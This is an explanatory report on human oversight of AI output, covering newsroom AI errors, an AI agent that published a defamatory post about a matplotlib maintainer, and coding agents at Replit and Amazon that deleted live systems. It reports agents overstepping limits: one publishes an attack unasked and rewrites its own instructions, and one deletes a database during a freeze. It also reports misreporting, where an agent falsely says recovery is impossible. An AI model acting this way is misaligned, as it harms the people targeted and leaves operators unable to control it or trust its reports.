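Errors are harder to correct once they have been copied. AP corrected its Netflix story, but other outlets had already published it, and uncorrected versions were still online when Nieman Reports wrote about the error two months later. In August 2016, Japan's weather agency cancelled a false alert of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake near Tokyo within seconds, according to the Anchorage Daily News, but at least one phone app had already passed it on, causing panic and disrupting some trains. Apple's summaries were even harder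 to correct, because the BBC did not know which readers had seen the false claim about Mangione and so could not send a correction specifically to them.

Some errors go unnoticed for much longer. Tobitt reports that in 2026 the New York Times published an AI tool's summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. It included the word "turncoats", which he had not used. The newspaper corrected the article more than two weeks later.

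Readers often blame someone other than the company that made the mistake. Microsoft's software wrote the poll about the woman's death, but readers attacked the Guardian's journalist. Apple's software wrote the claim about Mangione, which appeared under the BBC's logo. This weakens the incentive to check, since the platform saves the cost of an editor while a publisher or a named person suffers most of the damage. Public pressure can restore some of that incentive, as it did when Apple suspended its summaries, but a local newspaper, being far less well known than the BBC, might have waited much longer for an answer to the same complaint.

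Individual journalists have even less control. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter in Ohio, complained that the news site Cleveland.com had put her name on a story while she was on her honeymoon. She said she had not written or reviewed any of it. The site removed her name and credited the story to its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools and says its staff review and edit the results.

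## Human review in newsrooms and the Politico ruling

News organisations, like the technology companies Microsoft and Apple, have published AI text that no editor had read. At Politico, which covers US politics, the journalists' union challenged this practice under its contract. In November 2025 an arbitrator, who settles contract disputes outside the courts, ruled that Politico's use of two AI products had broken the contract. The central issue was whether text that a publisher's software writes and posts without an editor counts as the newsroom's journalism and so must meet its standards.

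### The contract and the live summaries

The PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. According to the union's account of the case, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to follow Politico's ethical standards and "involve human oversight", a phrase Tani quotes from the contract in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (2025).

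That phrase is looser than a requirement for approval before publication, because it could also cover an editor on the loop who only removes mistakes afterward. Politico's two products had no editor in either role, so the arbitrator did not have to decide whether correction after publication would be enough.

The first product, Live Summaries, appeared on Politico's homepage during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024. Staff had one hour's warning, according to Futurism. The software summarized the latest convention news, and Politico used it again for the vice-presidential debate that autumn. It invented quotes, misspelled names and used the terms "illegal immigrant" and "criminal migrants", which Politico's rules on language forbid. The union also complained that a summary had attributed political actions to the wrong people, Talking Biz News reported.

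Politico removed these errors without publishing corrections. A correction tells readers what was wrong, while a silent deletion helps only those who arrive later.

The arbitrator found that Politico had placed the summaries at the top of its homepage, with no human editing and outside its normal content system. A newsroom's content system usually lets an editor read a story before releasing it, so bypassing the system removed that opportunity for every summary.

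An approval step would have been practical here. Many news organisations cover conventions and debates in live blogs, where an editor reads each short entry before it appears. Checking a summary of a few sentences might delay publication by a minute or two, which matters far less to a reader than to a trading firm.

### Reports on request

The second product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, let subscribers to Politico's expensive professional service request a report on a policy topic. The software wrote about 500 words based on Politico's archive, with a headline and citations to articles by named journalists. Nobody reviewed the report before the subscriber received it.

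Staff tested the tool by asking what two invented groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about. According to the tool, the basket weavers were worried about a data privacy proposal in the House of Representatives, and the plumbers supported a bill to cut taxes on tips. Both proposals were real, and the passage about the basket weavers had a numbered citation. A reader who followed it might have found a genuine article about the proposal that didn't mention the basket weavers.

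This was a trick question, and few paying subscribers would ask it. But a subscriber could easily misremember the name of a real group, or ask about one that had taken no position on a bill, and receive an equally confident answer. The tool also made errors without any trick. One report described the "potential overturning" of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that had protected abortion rights, although the court had overturned it in 2022. Politico itself had broken the news that this was coming. The tool probably drew on articles from before the 2022 ruling, which could have been entirely correct when an editor approved them, and repeated them as current.

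Politico's product team later corrected this and some other errors that staff pointed out. So the journalists did review the tool, but only haphazardly and after its release.

### "Outside the newsroom"

Politico's management said the report tool was more like a search engine for its journalists' existing work and was not a substitute for them. Management told users emphatically that the product was still in testing. Subscribers had requested customised summaries more than any other feature, and the company said they were thrilled with the early results.

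At a hearing in July 2025, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz was asked whether he would publish some of the tool's error-filled output as articles. He said no, because the information and its organisation did "not reflect reality". But he argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply, since product and engineering teams had built the tool and editorial staff did not review its output. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, relays this testimony from Nieman Lab, which obtained the transcript.

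Part of this argument is circular. If the human oversight rule covers text only when an editor reviews it, the rule applies only to text that already complies, and a publisher can avoid it by removing the editor.

The comparison with a search engine is more persuasive. Nobody expects an editor to approve each page of search results, and reviewing each customised report would end the instant service that subscribers wanted. But a search engine mainly directs readers to articles that an editor has approved, while Report-Builder wrote new sentences, under Politico's brand, that no editor had seen. Politico could have made the tool more like a search engine by having it return passages from its articles word for word, with their dates. That would have prevented the invented lobbying campaigns, and readers could have seen that the passage about *Roe v. Wade* was out of date.

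Live Summaries were harder to defend in this way, because every visitor saw the same text where Politico puts its most important stories. Readers had little reason to care which department built the software.

### The ruling and the remedy

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025, finding that Politico had introduced both tools without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. He wrote that AI is the clear winner if the aim is speed at the sacrifice of accuracy and accountability, but that AI "as used in these instances" cannot yet match human work if accuracy and accountability are the minimum requirement.

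The ruling covers AI only "as used in these instances" and does not conclude that AI text is always worse or that Politico may never use it. It also interprets a single contract, so it does not bind other newsrooms, though they can cite it. A newsroom whose contract has no oversight clause would have had a much weaker case. The union presented the ruling as an important precedent for the whole industry. In the same week, it launched a national campaign called News Not Slop, as Ponsford (2025) reports in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*.

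The ruling left the remedy to negotiation. After several months, Politico and the union agreed that the company would shut down Report-Builder and not bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The agreement goes further than the contract, which would have allowed both tools with proper notice and oversight. Politico may have decided the products were not worth the cost of an editor, but the union's statement does not include the company's reasons.

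### Two newsrooms that kept a reviewer

In 2026 two other American publishers were using AI to write articles and requiring journalists to check them. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) describes the Content Scaling Agent at McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, the Miami Herald and other local papers. The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026) describes the "AI rewrite desk" at Cleveland's Plain Dealer, known online as Cleveland.com.

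| | McClatchy | The Plain Dealer |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI starts from | A reporter's existing story | A reporter's notes and quotes, or a press release |
| What it writes | New versions for particular audiences | A full draft |
| Who reviews the text | The reporters who worked on the original story | The rewrite desk's editor, then the reporter |
| Time for review | Fitted into the reporters' normal work | Fitted into a day in which some reporters file four stories |

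Shortening or rearranging a correct story can make it false, as happened with Apple's summaries of news alerts. That risk applies to McClatchy's system too, though it looks safer because the AI starts from finished journalism. A company negotiator told the Sacramento Bee's union that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts".

In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used the tool for an article about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of women who had accused him. According to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), the reporters behind the original article had reviewed the new one, as company policy required, and missed the mistake.

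These reporters' close knowledge of the subject may have made the error harder to see. A writer who already knows which woman said what can easily read the right meaning into a muddled sentence. To catch the error, they would have had to trace each statement back to a particular witness in their reporting material. CJR suggests another explanation, that the tool had given reporters the extra work of looking for inaccuracies they would never have introduced themselves.

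The paper removed the sentence but published no correction, which CJR calls an apparent violation of McClatchy's policy. Greg Farmer, the company's executive vice president of local news, said journalists had reviewed the article before publication and confirmed it was factual. He said an editor later changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made one statement. The two versions differ on whether the sentence was false or only unclear. Either way, the review had not caught wording that could have led a reader to link an allegation of assault to the wrong woman.

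Other published errors were smaller. Evening roundups at the Sacramento Bee confused the days of the week. The Stranger's *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI. Their Union Is Pushing Back* reports that union members at McClatchy's Washington State papers checked dozens of AI-generated lists and found errors in many of them. One list confused Point Ruston, a waterfront development, with the city of Ruston. Others credited the Tri-City Herald with guides that local organisations had written to promote themselves. The union has an interest in finding errors, and "many" is imprecise, but a reviewer with enough time should catch simple mistakes like these.

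### Whose name goes on the story

McClatchy's management says the tool helps the company reach new readers and gives reporters more time for original work. Eric Nelson, an executive, told staff that journalists who embraced it were "going to win", according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. The company also has financial reasons to want more articles. What’s New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, summarising a report based on a recorded staff meeting, mentions a $34 million fall in revenue. It adds that traffic to the AI articles looked promising but the subscriber figures were less encouraging.

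CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the Sacramento Bee's 40 journalists withheld their names from the tool's articles. Ariane Lange, the vice chair of their union, said they did not want the public to think they had approved the articles. Several McClatchy unions also filed grievances alleging that the company had not given the advance notice their contracts require.

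The reporters are in an odd position because company policy is for them to check articles they refuse to sign. Readers would take a reporter's byline to mean that someone who knows the story endorses the text. If the reporter doesn't, the byline would mislead them even when the facts are right. Reporters at the Idaho Statesman fear that refusing will put them at a disadvantage, because managers track page views and colleagues who accept the byline may get more.

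Papers disclose the tool to readers differently depending on their union contracts. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, names the reporter on its AI articles and adds that the text was "produced with AI assistance". The Sacramento Bee instead names an editor or the staff as a whole, with a similar note.

### The rewrite desk in Cleveland

At the Plain Dealer, a reporter sends notes and quotes to Joshua Newman, whom the paper hired in January 2026 as its AI rewrite specialist. He uses a version of ChatGPT to turn them into a draft, checks it and returns it to the reporter for a final review. The paper mostly uses this process for short, simple stories from three counties outside Cleveland.

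This is a stronger check than McClatchy's because two people read the draft, and the second has just gathered the facts and still has the notes. Leila Atassi, the editor responsible for the desk, told CJR for *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) that the AI sometimes makes things up and is most likely to get quotes wrong. Quotes are also among the easiest things to check, because the reporter can compare them with the notes word for word.

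In late February, about six weeks after the desk started work, Atassi said none of these errors had reached publication, though she could count only errors that somebody had noticed. One staff member at the paper told the Washington Post that the AI stories had minimal guardrails, despite claims of thorough editing and fact-checking. Chris Quinn, the paper's editor, disputed this and said a reporter and an editor review every story.

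The workload gives some reason for doubt. Reporters in the three counties are expected to file four stories a day, which in an eight-hour day leaves two hours to find each story, interview people, type up the notes and check the draft. Checking comes last, so it is the easiest part to shorten when the rest runs long. Some stories are only rewritten press releases, which leaves more time for the others.

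Quinn says AI has freed up an extra working day each week, and Atassi says reporters use that time to work more in the field. Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, calls the AI a teammate and says she still decides what the news is and what tone to use. Other journalists at the paper worry about quality, morale and jobs. One said an annual review had criticised them for using AI too little. Such pressure could also weaken the checking, since a reporter whose manager wants more AI stories has less reason to send back a poor draft.

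Kaitlin Durbin's complaint suggests a simpler weakness. She says she never reviewed the story published under her name during her honeymoon. If she is right, the reporter's final check did not happen as Quinn describes it. If the publishing system had required a reporter's approval of the text before adding a byline, the story would have waited or run without her name.

### A reading list that nobody checked

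In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer ran a supplement with a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. The list attributed most of the invented titles to well-known authors. A freelance writer had produced it with an AI chatbot for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers, and he admitted that he had not checked it.

At least three organisations could have stopped the list. King Features had a policy against AI-written material and apparently relied on the freelancer to follow it. The Sun-Times did not normally review such supplements because it assumed the supplier had an editorial process. The Inquirer also published the list. An editor could have exposed the problem by searching once for each of the 15 titles, which would have taken perhaps ten minutes.

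Adding reviewers helps only if they do not rely on one another. Suppose one careful editor catches 80 percent of errors and misses 20 percent. Two equally careful editors working independently would miss only 4 percent. But if each skims because the other is supposed to check, and catches only 30 percent, together they would miss 49 percent, which is worse than one careful editor working alone.

The Plain Dealer's two-stage review carries the same risk. The rewrite editor may assume the reporter will check the quotes, while the reporter assumes a returned draft is already free of errors. The paper could reduce this risk by making one person responsible for the quotes and the other for names, dates and figures.

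### Disclosure under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives publishers a legal reason to have a person review AI text. Article 50(4) requires an organisation to disclose when it has used AI to generate or manipulate text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaching it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

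The duty does not apply if two conditions are met:

- the text has gone through "a process of human review or editorial control"
- a person or a company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it

Live Summaries would have needed a label under this rule, because nobody edited them. Report-Builder is less clear, since each report went to one paying subscriber and might not count as informing the public. McClatchy's article about Swalwell would probably have been exempt, because reporters had reviewed it and the newspaper was responsible for it. The exemption depends on whether a review took place, so an article can qualify even if the review missed a serious error.

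The Act does not define "human review". It sets no minimum review time and does not require the reviewer to check facts, know the subject or be free to reject the text. Article 14's rule on human oversight is more detailed but covers only high-risk systems, which do not include those used for ordinary news writing. Because the Act refers to "human review or editorial control", a publisher could also argue that general editorial control is enough, even if no one has read a particular article.

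The European Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice on labelling AI content in December 2025. Under the draft, publishers that rely on the exemption would keep a record of who holds editorial responsibility, what staff and procedures they use for review, when someone approved the text, and which version. This record would make it harder for publishers to falsely claim that they had reviewed a text.

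Critics object that a publisher could avoid the label with a nominal review, such as having one employee click "approve" on 300 articles a day. It would have a motive, because surveys by Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, suggest that most people prefer news written by humans. The second condition does little to prevent this at a newspaper, which is already responsible for everything it prints.

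One argument for the exemption is that readers would learn little if every article made with any help from AI carried a label. A story that a reporter had researched and corrected line by line would have the same label as one that nobody had read before publication. Quinn makes a similar point when he compares AI to Microsoft Excel, which newspapers use without telling readers. The comparison fits spell-checking better than drafting a whole article, because AI can invent quotes in a draft and Excel does not.

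The draft code's records would show that a review took place, but not how good it was. For the Swalwell article, McClatchy could presumably have supplied the reviewers' names, the date and the approved version. A regulator would learn more from how long each review took and how often reviewers changed or rejected a draft. An employee who approves 300 articles in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, hardly enough time to read a 500-word article, let alone check it.

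## An AI agent's published attack on a programmer, 2026

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, had declined the agent's code. The agent apparently chose the subject itself, whereas Microsoft and Politico decided what their software would write about, even when no editor read the result. The person who ran the agent says they did not read the post before it was published. Two days after the post appeared, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said.

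### A declined code change

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case, Shambaugh describes a surge of poor AI-written contributions that volunteers struggled to review. The project therefore requires new code to have a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change.

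The agent submitted a small change on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and review each other's work. It reported that the change cut the time for one operation from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18, or 36 percent. Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. He had set the task aside for people new to the project, and he says in his second post that describing it took him longer than doing it would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the machine to be worthwhile.

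According to the agent's own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it next looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25 percent speedup from him, which it treated as proof of hypocrisy. It wrote a post accusing him of this, uploaded the post to its website with the command programmers use to upload code, and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The first link was wrong, so the agent deleted the comment and posted another.

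The post was about 1,100 words long. It accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised, but the post stayed online.

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. He was better placed than most people to defend himself because he already knew how such agents worked and had time to spend hours that day writing a reply.

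### How the agent was set up

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published their account in his fourth post. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Like Lobstar Wilde, the agent ran on OpenClaw. The operator ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but didn't protect anyone the agent might write about. They also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see all of the agent's activity.

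By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to read a checklist and decide whether to act, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. The operator also told this agent to schedule its own reminders to find projects, submit code, check for mentions of its name and respond. The agent could therefore learn of Shambaugh's refusal and react to it without a new instruction.

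A text file called SOUL.md set out the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, to "call things out" and not to stand down when it was right. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The file also told the agent to work things out for itself and ask only if it was stuck. That instruction did not require the agent to ask before publishing a post, since it could publish without help.

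The agent could also rewrite this file. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have been following an instruction that no person had written or approved.

The operator usually sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator typically answered, "you respond, dont ask me". This amounted to standing permission to respond without asking.

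The operator had asked for frequent blog posts as a way to follow the agent's work without getting messages from it. The public website therefore also served as the activity log, and the operator could check an entry only once it was public.

The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent passed on complaints about the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why they had left the agent running for six days.

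### How far a person directed it

In his third post, Shambaugh analysed the agent's activity on GitHub. It worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence that nobody had told it to attack, because the operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any time and has released no record of their messages.

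The operator denies ordering the attack. Their statement includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is an admission if read literally, but the surrounding sentences suggest that they left out the word "not". Shambaugh estimates the odds of three explanations. The last column of the table covers whether an approval step would have helped in each case.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence for it | Would the operator's approval have been a safeguard? |
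|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without direction | 75% | Long posts in quick succession, too fast for a person; an apology and no further attacks | Yes, if the operator read the draft |
| The operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | An anonymous operator who could have invented the account and the personality file | No |
| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | Many people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | No |

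Others were less sure. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said there was no way of knowing whether the agent had acted autonomously. The *matplotlib* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, says only that the agent "allegedly" published the post. The software developer Willison (2026) thought the agent was autonomous enough to have answered the refusal with a post of its own.

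Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether the operator wanted the attack, because either way personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. The operator's intent makes little difference to the harm, but it matters a great deal for prevention. If the operator wanted the attack, asking for their approval would not have stopped it, and only someone else, such as GitHub, could have done so.

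### A post nobody asked for

The Associated Press's automated earnings stories followed templates, and Apple's faulty summaries started from an edited news alert. If the operator's account is true, nobody asked for an article about Shambaugh and the agent chose the subject, the target and the accusations, so there was no template for anyone to check beforehand.

Publishing the attack was also an ordinary tool call. The agent uploaded it with the same command it used to upload notes about its code, and each time it sent a few text files to a website it was allowed to change. An automatic limit on the number or length of posts would not have stopped a single 1,100-word post.

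Matplotlib's approval step kept the agent's code out of the library, but the project had no control over what the agent published on its own website.

The operator could have had the agent save its posts as drafts and published them after reading them. Nobody was waiting for the post about Shambaugh, so a day's delay would have done no harm. Alternatively, the agent could have held back only posts that named a person. Software could have easily caught that post because it included Shambaugh's GitHub username. Still, an operator who had told the agent not to ask might have approved the draft without opening it.

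It is unclear whether the agent broke its instructions. The attack arguably violated the rule against being an asshole, but it was consistent with the lines about having strong opinions and not standing down. One case also can't show how often agents exceed their instructions, but researchers have measured this in experiments.

### Invented quotations at Ars Technica

Ars Technica published its article on Friday 13 February. The site had not contacted Shambaugh, and the article attributed sentences to his blog that did not appear there. One of them, a warning that communities built on volunteer effort would need new "tools and norms", was close enough to his real views to be believable.

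Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, took responsibility. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reports that he said he had been working from bed with a fever and had tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract word-for-word passages. In a statement on the social network Bluesky, reported by 404 Media, he said he had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of Shambaugh's own words. Shambaugh had guessed that a chatbot made up the quotations because his blog blocks AI programs from reading it. Edwards's account is better evidence because he was describing his own work.

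The site withdrew the article later the same day, 404 Media reported, and MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* also dates a retraction notice to that Friday. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts the removal two days later, probably because the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published his apology on 15 February. In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), Fisher called the quotations a "serious failure of our standards" and said a review of recent work had found no other problems.

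Unlike the agent's post, this article had human approval. Edwards said that he and his co-author, Kyle Orland, had written the text themselves, and both put their names to it. The article would probably have met the EU AI Act's loose condition of human review.

Such an approval does little to catch an invented quotation. A careful reader would have noticed the food bank in Microsoft's travel guide, but not these false sentences, because they were fluent and sounded like Shambaugh. More reviewers would have helped only if one of them had checked the blog. Orland said he had followed the site's AI rule to the best of his knowledge, which suggests that he trusted his colleague's quotations.

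An editor could check six quotations against the source in one minute if each search takes ten seconds. A simple program could do the same and hold back any article with a quotation that does not match. Shambaugh was the first person known to have compared the quotations with the source, and he did so after publication.

Ars Technica later fired Edwards, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* first reported. In April the site published its AI rules in *Our newsroom AI policy* (2026). Reporters may not use AI to generate, extract or summarise material they attribute to a named source, according to Random Chaos' *Ars Technica publishes its newsroom AI policy*. They may describe material as "reviewed" only if they have examined it themselves, and they must tell editors about any use of AI.

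These rules directly address the cause of the error, but an editor learns that a reporter used AI only if the reporter admits it. Ars Technica's *AI policy* (2026) says the standards have applied since AI tools became available, and Fisher acknowledged that the written policy had not prevented this failure. The policy also says that responsibility for AI-assisted work cannot pass to colleagues or editors. This makes clear who is to blame, but it would do harm if editors took it as a reason not to check the work.

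### Who answers for an unsupervised agent

Shambaugh sees the Ars Technica case as an example of accountability working. Readers knew whom to blame and left more than 1,300 comments, and the site apologised. He could not put the same pressure on the agent's operator, whose name he did not know. He writes that whoever deploys an agent is in theory responsible for it, but that anyone can run OpenClaw on a home computer without registering.

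The operator still bears the largest share of responsibility under any of the three explanations. Either they directed the attack or they gave an agent a public website, told it not to ask and let it continue after the complaints. They could have switched the agent off or taken away its access to the website, although the agent wrongly claimed in a later comment that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the account then became inactive on GitHub.

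OpenClaw's developers could not have switched the agent off, since their free software runs on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, but they choose its default settings. The standard personality file instructs an agent to be resourceful before asking and lets it edit the file. Requiring approval for public posts by default would help with careless operators, although anyone who wanted to harass people could remove the requirement.

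The companies that supply the models also had limited control. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write this kind of attack when used on their companies' websites, but an operator can run an open model with weaker safeguards on a home computer.

GitHub hosted the declined request, the agent's comments and its website, so GitHub could have acted without knowing who the operator was. But it could have removed the post only after publication, and Shambaugh asked it not to delete the account because he wanted a public record of what had happened. In his posts, Shambaugh mentions no rule changes by GitHub or OpenClaw's developers in response.

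Shambaugh wants laws that would require AI agents to be identified, make their owners traceable and liable, and oblige platforms to enforce these rules. Requiring every user to prove their identity would harm people with good reasons to write anonymously. A rule for agents alone would be fairer, but platforms would have to recognise which accounts are agents. Even after studying 59 hours of this account's activity, Shambaugh still saw a 5 percent chance that it was a person.

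## Coding agents at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS

Matplotlib's volunteers could turn down MJ Rathbun's code because the agent had no power to add it to the library itself. Many companies give their coding agents more access. At Replit and at a small firm called PocketOS, agents deleted live databases despite written rules that should have prevented it. At Amazon, an agent reportedly took down a service, although its changes normally need two people's approval.

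### How a change normally reaches users

In most software companies, a programmer writes a change on a separate copy of the code. Automated tests check that the changed program gives the expected results, and a colleague reads the change (code review). The company then puts the new version into use through a staged release, and returns to the old version (a rollback) if something goes wrong. Engineers also keep several environments, which are separate copies of the whole system. They try out changes in a development or staging environment, while customers use the production environment.

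These steps protect against bad code, but an agent can cause damage without writing any. If it has credentials, such as a password or an access token (a string of characters that shows a program is authorized to do something), it can send commands directly to the production environment. A command to delete a database involves no new code for a colleague to review or for tests to check, and it can remove every customer's data at once. Human engineers with the same credentials can do this too, so companies limit who has them.

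### Replit's code freeze, July 2025

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the professional network SaaStr, was testing it for 12 days, according to NDTV. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system. He had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", SFist (2025) reports. The agent deleted his live database anyway. It held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

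Lemkin had in effect asked for an approval step, but it existed only as text in his conversation with the agent. The agent kept its access to the database, and Replit's software evidently did not enforce the freeze. A company can enforce a freeze by withdrawing everyone's permission to change production until the freeze ends. This hard block would have worked whether or not the agent followed instructions.

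The agent's own explanations drew much of the attention. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. These answers are weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain its behaviour will produce a plausible account that may have little to do with how it arrived at the command.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then found that the rollback did work, as his posts in LatestLY show. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually, which may describe the same step. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that Replit still had.

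Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company keeps backups and that users can restore a whole project with one click. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also removes everything else that has changed since the chosen moment, including the user's own edits and any changes to the database.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Over the following weekend Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that agents would no longer experiment with new code on live data. Replit also improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases was the most important of these changes, because it does not depend on the agent following instructions or the user choosing the right mode.

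### Amazon and the Kiro tool, December 2025

The evidence about Amazon is harder to assess because the company disputes much of what journalists reported. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, described a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, in mid-December engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use, and the agent concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

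Amazon published a rebuttal under its own name. The main points compare as follows.

| Question | Financial Times | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was it? | A 13-hour interruption | A "brief" and "extremely limited" event, with no customer inquiries |
| What did it affect? | A system used by customers | AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions |
| What caused it? | Engineers let the agent act without human intervention | User error, in the form of a role with the wrong access settings |
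| Was there another outage at AWS? | Employees said AI tools had been involved in two | "Entirely false" |

The two accounts overlap more than Amazon's tone suggests. In its reply, Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it gave no alternative to the 13-hour figure. When discussing the second outage, an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. The newspaper was therefore apparently wrong about the division, but an incident of some kind did take place.

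Amazon mainly argues that the wrong access settings could have caused the same trouble with any tool, or with a person typing commands by hand. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* supports this by reporting that Kiro normally needs approval from two people to push changes, but had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were broader than expected. With the right settings, the agent could not have deleted the environment without approval.

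But access settings only determine what a tool can do, and in the newspaper's account the agent chose the deletion. Amazon called the involvement of AI a "coincidence". Gizmodo objected that a person could have made the same error but didn't. An engineer with that access would probably have hesitated before deleting a whole working environment to repair a fault in it. The most reasonable reading is that the settings and the agent's choice were both necessary. Amazon has a commercial reason to play down the agent's choice, because it sells agents like Kiro, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous and may have had grievances.

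Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, so a colleague now has to approve the access. This fits the cause that Amazon named, but it would do less to stop an agent from making a bad choice within properly approved access.

### The March outages and senior sign-off

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four incidents of the highest severity in one week. In the worst, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time.

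Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, discussed the outages at a weekly meeting. An internal document for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone deleted that reference before the meeting and that the Financial Times saw both versions. Treadwell also wrote that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

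The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the rule that reportedly followed, which required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. On its website, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. According to Amazon, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's own systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had already corrected parts of its first report.

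Other leaked documents suggest how both sides could be partly right. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Treadwell announced temporary measures to add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 of the most important retail systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* says they were to last 90 days. If the measures covered every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI even though its engineers needed more approvals than before. This is only a guess, and it does not explain why the document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a cause.

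Whether or not Amazon adopted the sign-off rule, a company might want one for several reasons. A junior engineer who asks an agent for a change may not understand the result well enough to defend it, and a senior engineer may know that a harmless-looking setting once caused an outage. Sign-off also gives the senior engineer a reason to ask what the change is for.

A weakness of requiring senior engineers to review AI-assisted changes is the workload. Suppose a senior engineer supervises six juniors, and each produces five AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes per change, reviewing all 30 takes seven and a half hours, which leaves almost no time for anything else. The senior engineer will either delay the changes or start approving them unread.

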